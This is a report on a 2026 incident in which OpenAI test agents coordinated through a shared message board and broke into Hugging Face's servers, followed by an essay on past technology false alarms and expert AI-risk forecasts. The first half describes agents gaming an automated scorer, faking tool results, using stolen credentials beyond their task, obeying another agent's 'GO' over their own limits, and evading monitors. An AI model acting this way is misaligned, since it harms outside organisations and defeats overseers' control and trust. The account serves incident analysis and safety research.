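### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a test in which an agent has to break into software through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of data, called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI ran the test with tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox with no internet access and no permitted way to contact the others. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents that joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

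Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on these 198 began looking for other ways to pass. On 8 July some of them discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a shared service that supplied software packages. Three hours after the first message on what became the main message board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those the agents discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

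Use of the message board spread a little like an infection, since agents joined when they came across messages from others. But OpenAI had launched every agent, and the agents were not copying themselves, so the board could never have more agents than OpenAI had started.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive the scorer. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents had obtained the flag, so they could have passed just by submitting it.

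On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that were already public and posted them to the board. The next morning it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data, and hundreds of agents stopped their own work to help. About 700 took part in all. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

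### What the agents were after

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives were often hard to tell apart. If the classifications are right, though, keeping the answers off the internet would not have prevented the attack.

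Many agents wrote in their chains of thought that Hugging Face was outside their task. One continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated the post as authorisation.

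Some agents refused to take part. One asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. No agent tried to alert a human, and in about 1,300 transcripts Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered doing so.

Agents also tampered with their own records. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked results from tools, all of them small tests that were easy to spot. The agents wrote about fooling the automated scorer but rarely about hiding anything from people. This is somewhat reassuring, but the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the transcripts, which were too long for three people to read. The same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

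### Missed warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to how much OpenAI could have noticed earlier. The company's own account gives four occasions:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp the significance of the board |
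| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

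The discovery on 5 July came after the agents had used the package service so heavily that it stopped working. Overload had exposed the Morris worm in much the same way. Rebuilding the service erased the messages, but agents had a new board running within two days. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the old board. It later found that the training had rewarded some communication of this kind, and erasing the messages did not remove what the model had learned.

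The attack was mostly over before OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July the two companies discovered they were investigating some of the same stolen credentials.

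OpenAI then stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and cut off the package service. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything that used the research model or closely related models. Six days later it found one more version still running. OpenAI could stop its models throughout, but for a while it did not have a complete list of what was running.

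OpenAI also had to correct its public description of the incident. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, records that the company added the use of four accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI also stated that Astra, its next flagship model, had not been involved. According to the technical report, the agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July included some from a different model in the same family as Astra.

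### Other incidents on live systems

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured hacking tests, the earliest in April. One model, Mythos 5, published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). AISI also published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own hacking tests, which included 122 runs with live internet access. OpenAI said the AISI case was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

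Some incidents happened during research tasks, when nobody had asked the agents to hack anything. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian national healthcare database while doing research. The break-in happened in June but became public only in September.

In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes two cases. At the Department of Education, agents found and used keys that gave access to government data, but gathered only public information. In the other, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. Transluce,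 a company that evaluates AI, said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Education Department's site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

Counts of these incidents vary with the definition. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The security company Manifold counted 59 publicly reported cases of agents causing harm their operators did not intend between July 2025 and September 2026. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A rate can't be calculated from these figures because nobody has published how many times agents ran without incident.

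### How far the agents got

The step from a minor breach to a permanent loss of control is large, and it helps to divide it into stages:

| Stage | Documented in 2026? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acting outside the assigned task | Yes, repeatedly | The message board, the posting of government information |
| Reaching outside systems | Yes | Hugging Face, the Australian database, the three organisations breached by Anthropic's models |
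| Persisting or copying itself there | Persisting, in a limited sense; copying, no | Programs left on other people's servers, but no known copy of a model's weights |
| Resisting removal | Weak signs only | Agents regained access to OpenAI's systems after it had closed earlier routes |
| Becoming impossible to stop | No | Every known agent stopped when its run ended or its operator shut it down |

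During the attack, agents left a small program on Hugging Face's servers that kept fetching and running new commands. This gave them lasting access, but the program was not a copy of the agents, which were still running on OpenAI's computers. Without them, the program would have received no new commands.

The evidence for resistance is weaker. On 19 July, agents from another research model found keys that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's package service and used them to regain administrator control. Removing one group of agents may therefore not undo what it did, but there is no evidence that the earlier agents left the keys so that later ones could regain control. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, some agents decided to wait and one reported the loss to the board.

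Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results would help the others defeat the scorer. This fits the general argument that agents will do whatever serves their goal, but not the simpler prediction that they will try to keep themselves running.

By the strict definition, the attack on Hugging Face was a containment breach and not an AI escape, because OpenAI could have ended it at any time. OpenAI did not do so because it did not know about the attack. Agents first reached the internet through the package service on 26 May, and OpenAI did not bring the activity under control until 20 July, 55 days later. An agent able to copy itself could have done so in that time.

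### Bad configuration or bad behaviour

Many security specialists see these cases as ordinary failures. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focuses on gaps in monitoring and missed warnings. A lot of evidence supports this view. OpenAI had given agents impossible tasks and a shared service with undiscovered flaws, and had not used monitors it already ran elsewhere. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

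OpenAI also repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products, and found that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The same reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers. Seven agents could not have organised the same campaign, but it took only one agent to find the credentials that the others used.

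The opposing view is that capable agents pursued their tasks past limits they had recognised. The test's instructions allowed only one route to the flag, and many agents wrote that Hugging Face was off limits before attacking it. An impossible task explains why an agent got stuck, but not why it broke into another company. One of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last.

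OpenAI's account of the research model's training supports this second view. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. Such probing became more common as training went on. OpenAI accepts both explanations, naming misaligned behaviour and missing safeguards as causes.

If bad configuration was the main cause of these incidents, working tasks and better sandboxes should nearly eliminate them. But agents will use whatever gaps remain if their own behaviour was the main cause, and more capable agents will find smaller gaps. In September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This supports both explanations, since somebody had made another mistake and an agent had again exploited it.

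An experiment could better separate the two explanations. Researchers could put the same model in a sealed copy of the July environment, with an apparent way out, and vary whether the tasks were solvable and whether the instructions explicitly put other systems off limits. The configuration would explain most of what happened if agents given solvable tasks and clear limits stayed inside, but not if many still left. AISI's simulation, in which clearer instructions cut attacks thirtyfold, suggests that both explanations may be partly right.

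Outsiders cannot do this experiment with the research model because OpenAI encrypted it and locked it away after the attack. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented Wijk and colleagues from questioning the model. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and study their training data.

Public reports of these incidents usually lack important details. Manifold found that only 24 per cent of the incidents on its list came with a full explanation of the cause, and only 12 per cent named the exact model and version, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). The median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. Companies may have detected many of the incidents much sooner, so this figure is a better measure of how quickly they disclose incidents than of how quickly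 they detect them.

### The pauses

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic halting external hacking tests and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

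OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing the incidents on government websites. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which puts the start of the pause at 20 September, five days before the announcement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to the configuration error.

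During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming. OpenAI reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a more difficult route existed.

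On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the reviewers had not verified this.

These pauses are good evidence that developers can still stop training their own models, even under commercial pressure, but much weaker evidence that anyone could stop a model running somewhere else. Nobody had to try that in 2026, because no model is known to have copied itself beyond its developer's reach.

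OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By 1 December AISI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A model withheld from the public can still cause a breach from inside the developer. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, for example, was never meant for release.

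Fast detection matters more for that danger. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something serious. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In July the agents took almost 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, so a response within an hour would have left them little time to do so.

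OpenAI says its current monitors would have triggered an alert more than a day before the break-in. That claim is plausible, but it probably makes the monitors look better than they are, because the company improved them using what it learned from the attack.

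## Past false alarms and expert forecasts as evidence

People who doubt that AI will escape human control often argue that earlier fears of runaway technology came to nothing, so this one probably will too. The argument is most persuasive when the old fear now looks absurd, as do the fears of polywater and grey goo, which faded for different reasons.

### Polywater

In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, a chemist in the Russian city of Kostroma, condensed water vapour in hair-thin glass tubes. In some of them he found a second liquid, denser than water. Boris Deryagin, who directed the Institute of Physical Chemistry in Moscow, took over the research. According to Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020), his team found that the liquid froze at about −40 °C and boiled at around 200 °C, and he became convinced that it was the most stable form of water. In June 1969 the American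 chemist Ellis Lippincott and his colleagues reported in *Science* that the liquid's spectrum matched no known substance. They suggested that its molecules were linked in a honeycomb network and named it polywater.

If polywater was the most stable form of water, ordinary water might turn into it on contact, like the fictional ice-nine that physicists later mentioned in the debate over colliders. Frank Donahoe, a physicist at Wilkes College in Pennsylvania, warned of this in a letter to *Nature* in October 1969, when all the polywater in existence would have filled little more than a thimble. Atlas Obscura's *Polywater, the Soviet Scientific Secret That Made the World Gulp* quotes him as calling polywater "(potentially) the most dangerous material on earth" and warning that once it spread through the soil, it would be too late to act. Distillations omits the word "potentially", which makes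 him sound more certain than he was. Lippincott thought the danger slight but advised care, according to Time's *Unnatural Water*.

One good reply required no experiments. Some people thought silica, the main ingredient of glass and sand, helped polywater to form. The chemist Joel Hildebrand pointed out that water and silica had been in contact for millions of years, so it was hard to see why any ordinary water was left. *Polywater* (Manning, Adams and colleagues, 1972), a Canadian government study, cites his remark and dismisses Donahoe's letter as science fiction. Hildebrand's argument has the same structure as the cosmic-ray argument that colliders are safe.

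Chemical analysis then showed that polywater did not exist. Manning and colleagues made some of the liquid themselves and found that it was mainly a solution of silicic acid, which forms when water dissolves silica from glass. At Bell Labs in New Jersey, Denis Rousseau found large amounts of sodium and other impurities in his samples. After a game of handball, he wrung the sweat from his T-shirt and put it in a spectrometer. The sweat's spectrum matched that of polywater. He published the result in January 1971, 15 months after Donahoe's letter.

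In 1965 Deryagin's group had already reported similar changes in acetone, methanol and acetic acid. Manning and colleagues note that acetone molecules cannot link up in the way the polywater theory required, so something other than a new structure of water was probably responsible. Deryagin had conceded by 1973. Physics Today's *Anomalous water* reports that his group had found silicon or other impurities even in its cleanest samples.

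### Grey goo

The engineer Eric Drexler started the second scare in 1986 with a calculation in his book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined an "assembler", a machine smaller than a cell that builds things by putting atoms in place. He supposed that a self-copying assembler would contain a billion atoms and place a million of them per second, so each copy would take 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, one machine would have become more than 68 billion. Within a day, the copies would weigh a ton. Freitas and Merkle reproduce the passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004).

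If the doubling continued, the copies would outweigh the Earth after about 38 hours. The descendants of a bacterium that divided every 20 minutes would outweigh the Earth in about 44 hours, but real bacteria run out of food first. Drexler's figures are correct for a machine "floating in a bottle of chemicals". Whether such machines could spread outdoors depends on how well they could find materials and energy there, which the calculation leaves out. Drexler addressed this elsewhere in the book, warning that tough artificial bacteria might out-compete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days.

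According to Ball, the idea reached a wide public only in 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote about it in *Wired*. Joy (2000) thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, and that grey goo could result from "a simple laboratory accident". He had doubted that nanotechnology would work any time soon until a physicist told him in 1999 that electronic circuits made of single molecules had become practical. He also repeated in the article the figure of three in a million for the Trinity test, as if somebody had calculated it. Some environmental groups later called for a moratorium on nanotechnology.

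Also in 2000, Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* made a first attempt to quantify the danger. Breaking down living matter and rebuilding it as machines would give off heat. Freitas estimated that replicators working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would run hotter, so people could detect them sooner. People would therefore probably have some warning, but they might still be unable to stop the process, just as beekeepers in Mexico could not keep out African bees despite decades of warning.

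In July 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, a report the government had requested. It found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future, and paid more attention to whether tiny manufactured particles might be toxic.

A month earlier, Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had revised the original idea in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. They argued that nobody needed free-floating replicators, because simple robot arms fixed inside a factory would do the work better. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a press release about the paper, an arm taken out of the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. The factory could not move and would need purified materials. Runaway replicators remained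 possible in theory, but only as "the product of a deliberate and difficult engineering process".

Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction" and regretted giving it such a catchy name. He was more worried about deliberate uses of the technology, such as making powerful weapons in huge numbers. Phoenix and Drexler had good reasons to say engineers would prefer factories, but Drexler also had an interest in calming people because he thought the fear was holding back research.

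### Why these scares say little about AI

The polywater and grey goo scares provide little evidence about a technology already in use, because nobody built the dangerous thing and found it safe. Polywater did not exist, and grey goo has done no harm because nobody has built an assembler. More than 20 years ago, Phoenix and Drexler explained why nobody needed to build one, so the reassurance about grey goo also relied on a lack of incentive. Companies, by contrast, want AI agents that can work for long periods without supervision, and some of these agents have already gone beyond their permitted limits.

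It is hard to judge a fear by the other fears raised alongside it. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) warned about grey goo, but also that advanced AI systems "could maneuver people out of existence". He was more confident about assemblers than about AI, which he thought would require new science. Forty years later there are no assemblers, but AI systems write software and break into computer networks. A reader who dismissed the whole book because of grey goo would also have dismissed its more accurate warning about AI.

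### What ten false alarms would show

Suppose a sceptic lists ten past alarms, all of them false. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the next case from such a record. It begins by treating every possible rate of true alarms, from none to all, as equally likely. If s out of n past alarms came true, the chance that the next one will is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no true alarms in ten, this gives 1/12, or about 8 per cent. That would be a large risk for an outcome that could affect everyone. Ten false alarms in a row are also compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with up to 26 per cent of such alarms being true.

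The result depends heavily on the starting assumption. Someone who started out as confident as if they had already seen 98 other false alarms would get 1/110, or just under 1 per cent. Ten cases are too few to settle which starting assumption is right.

The rule also assumes that the cases are comparable, and the choice of cases can decide the answer:

| Alarms counted | True alarms | Chance that the next is true |
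|---|---|---|
| Burning the air, colliders, gene splicing, polywater and grey goo | 0 of 5 | 14 per cent |
| Only the three in which people went on to do what others had feared | 0 of 3 | 20 per cent |
| All five, plus the warnings about Chernobyl's control rods and live influenza vaccines | 2 of 7 | 33 per cent |

Dropping polywater and grey goo raises the estimate only because the rule starts at 50 per cent when there are no cases, and a shorter list leaves the estimate closer to that figure. The last row is also debatable, since nobody has confirmed that a vaccine trial released the influenza of 1977, and the warning was about a different strain. But the row shows how a list of famous scares can mislead, because people remember polywater for the embarrassment but tend to forget a warning that came true and remember the accident instead.

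Some alarms are hard to classify. In August 1945 Freda Kirchwey, the editor of *The Nation*, argued that without a powerful international authority over the bomb, the end of humanity was only a matter of time. *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*, also in *The Nation*, says it is still hard to call her wrong. A sceptic could count her warning as another false alarm, since no such authority exists and humanity has survived. Someone else could instead treat the period since 1945 as 81 years without a nuclear war. Applied to those years, Laplace's rule puts the chance of at least one such war in the next 80 years at about 49 per cent. This estimate is crude because the danger varies from year to year, but it is much less reassuring than the words "false alarm" suggest.

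### Precautions, and disasters that leave no historians

An alarm can also look false because people acted on it. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them, and the layer has begun to recover. Anyone who counted only disasters would record the warning as a false alarm. It is less clear how much repairs helped with the computer date problem of 2000. Programmers fixed much of the affected software and few serious failures followed, but countries that had done much less also had few, so some of the work was probably unnecessary. The rules that followed Asilomar probably guarded against a danger that did not exist.

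World-ending disasters raise a further problem, the observer selection effect, which also weakens the argument from the Earth's survival. If each of ten technologies had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, about 35 per cent of planets would survive all ten, and historians on those planets would count all ten as false alarms. As The Nation points out about nuclear war, if the worst happened, probably nobody would be left to confirm that Kirchwey had been right.

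The past still provides some evidence despite this effect, which applies only to disasters that leave no observers. A record without smaller escapes, for instance, would still be informative. The effect also matters much less when people know why an alarm was false. Rousseau's finding that polywater was contaminated would be just as convincing if humanity had survived until then by luck.

Those explanations give sceptics a better argument than the number of false alarms does. Hildebrand's reply and the cosmic-ray argument both suggest that most of the simple processes by which matter could run away have already occurred in nature, so a new physical or biological process should usually die out. This is a good reason to expect most fears of that kind to be false, but it applies less well to organisms in new places, as the African bees showed, and hardly at all to AI, which has no such record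 in nature.

### Panics about radio, television and phones

Sceptics also cite worries about novels, radio, television and now smartphones. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the psychologist Amy Orben, begins with a 1941 study in which a paediatrician judged more than half of the children she examined to be severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Few people would worry about radio that way today.

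Orben describes a cycle with four stages. A new technology becomes popular and people worry about its effect on the young. Politicians then turn to scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no general theory for applying what they learned about the last technology. By the time good evidence arrives, people are worrying about something newer. Orben calls the cycle Sisyphean, after the figure in Greek myth who had to push a boulder up a hill forever and saw it roll back down each time.

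She mainly criticizes how researchers respond to such fears, though her argument is often taken to mean that the fears are always baseless. Slow, repetitive research could miss a real harm as easily as it could prolong a false alarm. A panic may also fade just because people got used to the harm, so its fading is weak evidence that the harm was imaginary.

Social harms and physical runaways differ in ways that limit what we can learn about one from the other. Television may affect how children sleep or what they buy, but it cannot spread on its own to households that choose not to have it. Its effects accumulate over years, and parents or governments can change the rules as evidence comes in. If a process has a k above 1, waiting that long for evidence could let it spread too far to contain. Orben's cycle is more relevant to passive loss of control, in which people gradually come to depend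 on AI, because that danger also develops through everyday use and researchers may again learn about it too late.

### What experts and forecasters have estimated

Another way to judge the risk is to ask experts. Katja Grace, who had studied Asilomar as a possible model for AI safety, also leads a series of surveys for the research group AI Impacts. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), she and her colleagues questioned people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences. In the autumn of 2023 they received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15 per cent. Different respondents answered different versions of the question about catastrophe:

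| What the respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5 per cent | 16 per cent |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5 per cent | 14 per cent |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcomes | 10 per cent | 19 per cent |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Naming a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Because the median doubled with the wording, the estimates should be treated as rough expressions of concern rather than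 measurements.

The response rate adds some uncertainty. People who worry about AI may have been keener to answer, although busy researchers who worry may also have ignored the email. Even if everyone who did not reply thought the risk was zero, several hundred published AI researchers would still have put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent or more. The survey is therefore good evidence that the concern extends beyond a few eccentrics, but much weaker evidence that it is justified, because building AI systems does not make someone good at forecasting how those systems will affect the world.

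In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, debated various dangers with 80 experts for months. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), which describes the tournament, defines a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

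| AI risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.1 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Extinction | 0.38 per cent | 3 per cent |

These are median estimates. The organisers offered rewards for persuasive arguments, but the two groups' estimates hardly converged. In a later project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years, over which both thought extinction or other severe harm from AI was fairly likely. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing and how well people would adapt.

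Some of the short-term forecasts made in 2022 can now be checked. In 2025 the institute reported that both groups had underestimated the progress of AI. The superforecasters had given an AI system a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts had given it an 8.6 per cent chance. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025. AI researchers have also moved their forecasts earlier. In the AI Impacts survey of 2022, the median estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 2060, and in the survey a year later it was 2047.

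These errors are a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' low estimates of the danger, since faster progress than they expected leaves less time to prepare. But a forecaster who misjudged AI's progress in mathematics competitions could still be right that AI will not kill everyone. The institute found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about the long-term risks. Joy, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress when he confidently forecast assemblers within 20 years.

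These estimates are judgments, as Compton's three in a million probably was, and none comes from a calculation like the one about igniting the air. Nobody can score them in the usual way, because the absence of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be compatible with both an estimate of 0.38 per cent and one of 12 per cent. The estimates are also for extinction or mass death rather than for escape, which might kill nobody.

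### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

By 2026 the atomic bomb had become the most common comparison for AI. The American energy secretary had called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security. Most people who make the comparison are thinking of the arms race rather than the fear that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. That fear is the closer parallel to AI escape because it was about a process that nobody could stop once it had started.

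Defenders of the comparison use it mainly to explain why rivals find it hard to slow down. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, takes three situations from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects would both do better by keeping quiet, but each gains by betraying the other. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Applied to two AI developers, or to the United States and China, the games lead to different advice:

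| Game | Best choice if the rival races | Best choice if the rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Race | Race |
| Chicken | Slow down | Race |
| Stag Hunt | Race | Slow down |

Which game fits depends on how dangerous the players think the race is, so forecasters who disagree about the danger also disagree about which game the world is in. A government that thinks the risk of disaster is tiny will see a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which slowing down only helps its rival. One that thinks a race would probably end in extinction should see a game of Chicken, in which losing is better than crashing. In a Stag Hunt, each side will slow down if it trusts the other to do the same, so inspections to check whether a rival has slowed down would help most there.

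Another defence, published by the progressive news site Common Dreams, argues that people exaggerate the differences between the two arms races, such as the profits that AI companies can make. It concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have influence and must accept responsibility for how they use it. The history supports this only in part. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the bomb project in 1944, after learning that Germany was not going to build a bomb, but the work continued. The biologists of 1974 obtained a pause, but they acted together and were not competing with an enemy.

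Critics object that the comparison overlooks who is in charge. An article in Mint calls the two projects polar opposites because the American government started the bomb project, oversaw it, controlled the technology afterwards and understood the science. The article is right about the government's role, and the difference matters because a government that wants to stop an AI project must first find out what a private company is doing. The claim about understanding is more doubtful. The project's scientists understood the physics, but it is unclear whether the country's political leaders ever heard about the risk of igniting the air.

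War on the Rocks accepts the comparison as a warning about leaving huge decisions to one person, but explains where it fails. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, but voters choose presidents, Congress can impeach them, and officers can refuse illegal orders. Nobody elects the head of an AI company. Armed forces also keep nuclear weapons locked up and guarded, whereas AI companies earn money by giving as many people as possible access to their models.

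That difference also matters for containment. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are scarce, hard to make and can be counted by inspectors, and using a bomb destroys it. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them perfectly in the time it takes to transfer a file, without removing the original. A treaty modelled on nuclear inspections might work for the large data centres that train new models, because they are expensive and hard to hide, but it would do much less about a model that had already got out.

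Kluth thinks the Cold War games stop applying once AI systems become players. The drivers in Chicken both want to live, and deterrence relied on leaders who did too. In the attack on Hugging Face, some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs, so a threat to shut them down might not have deterred them. The Nation points to another difference. In the close calls of the Cold War, somebody had to give the order to launch, and a few times somebody refused. Hundreds of agents joined the Hugging Face attack without an order from any person, though some others refused.
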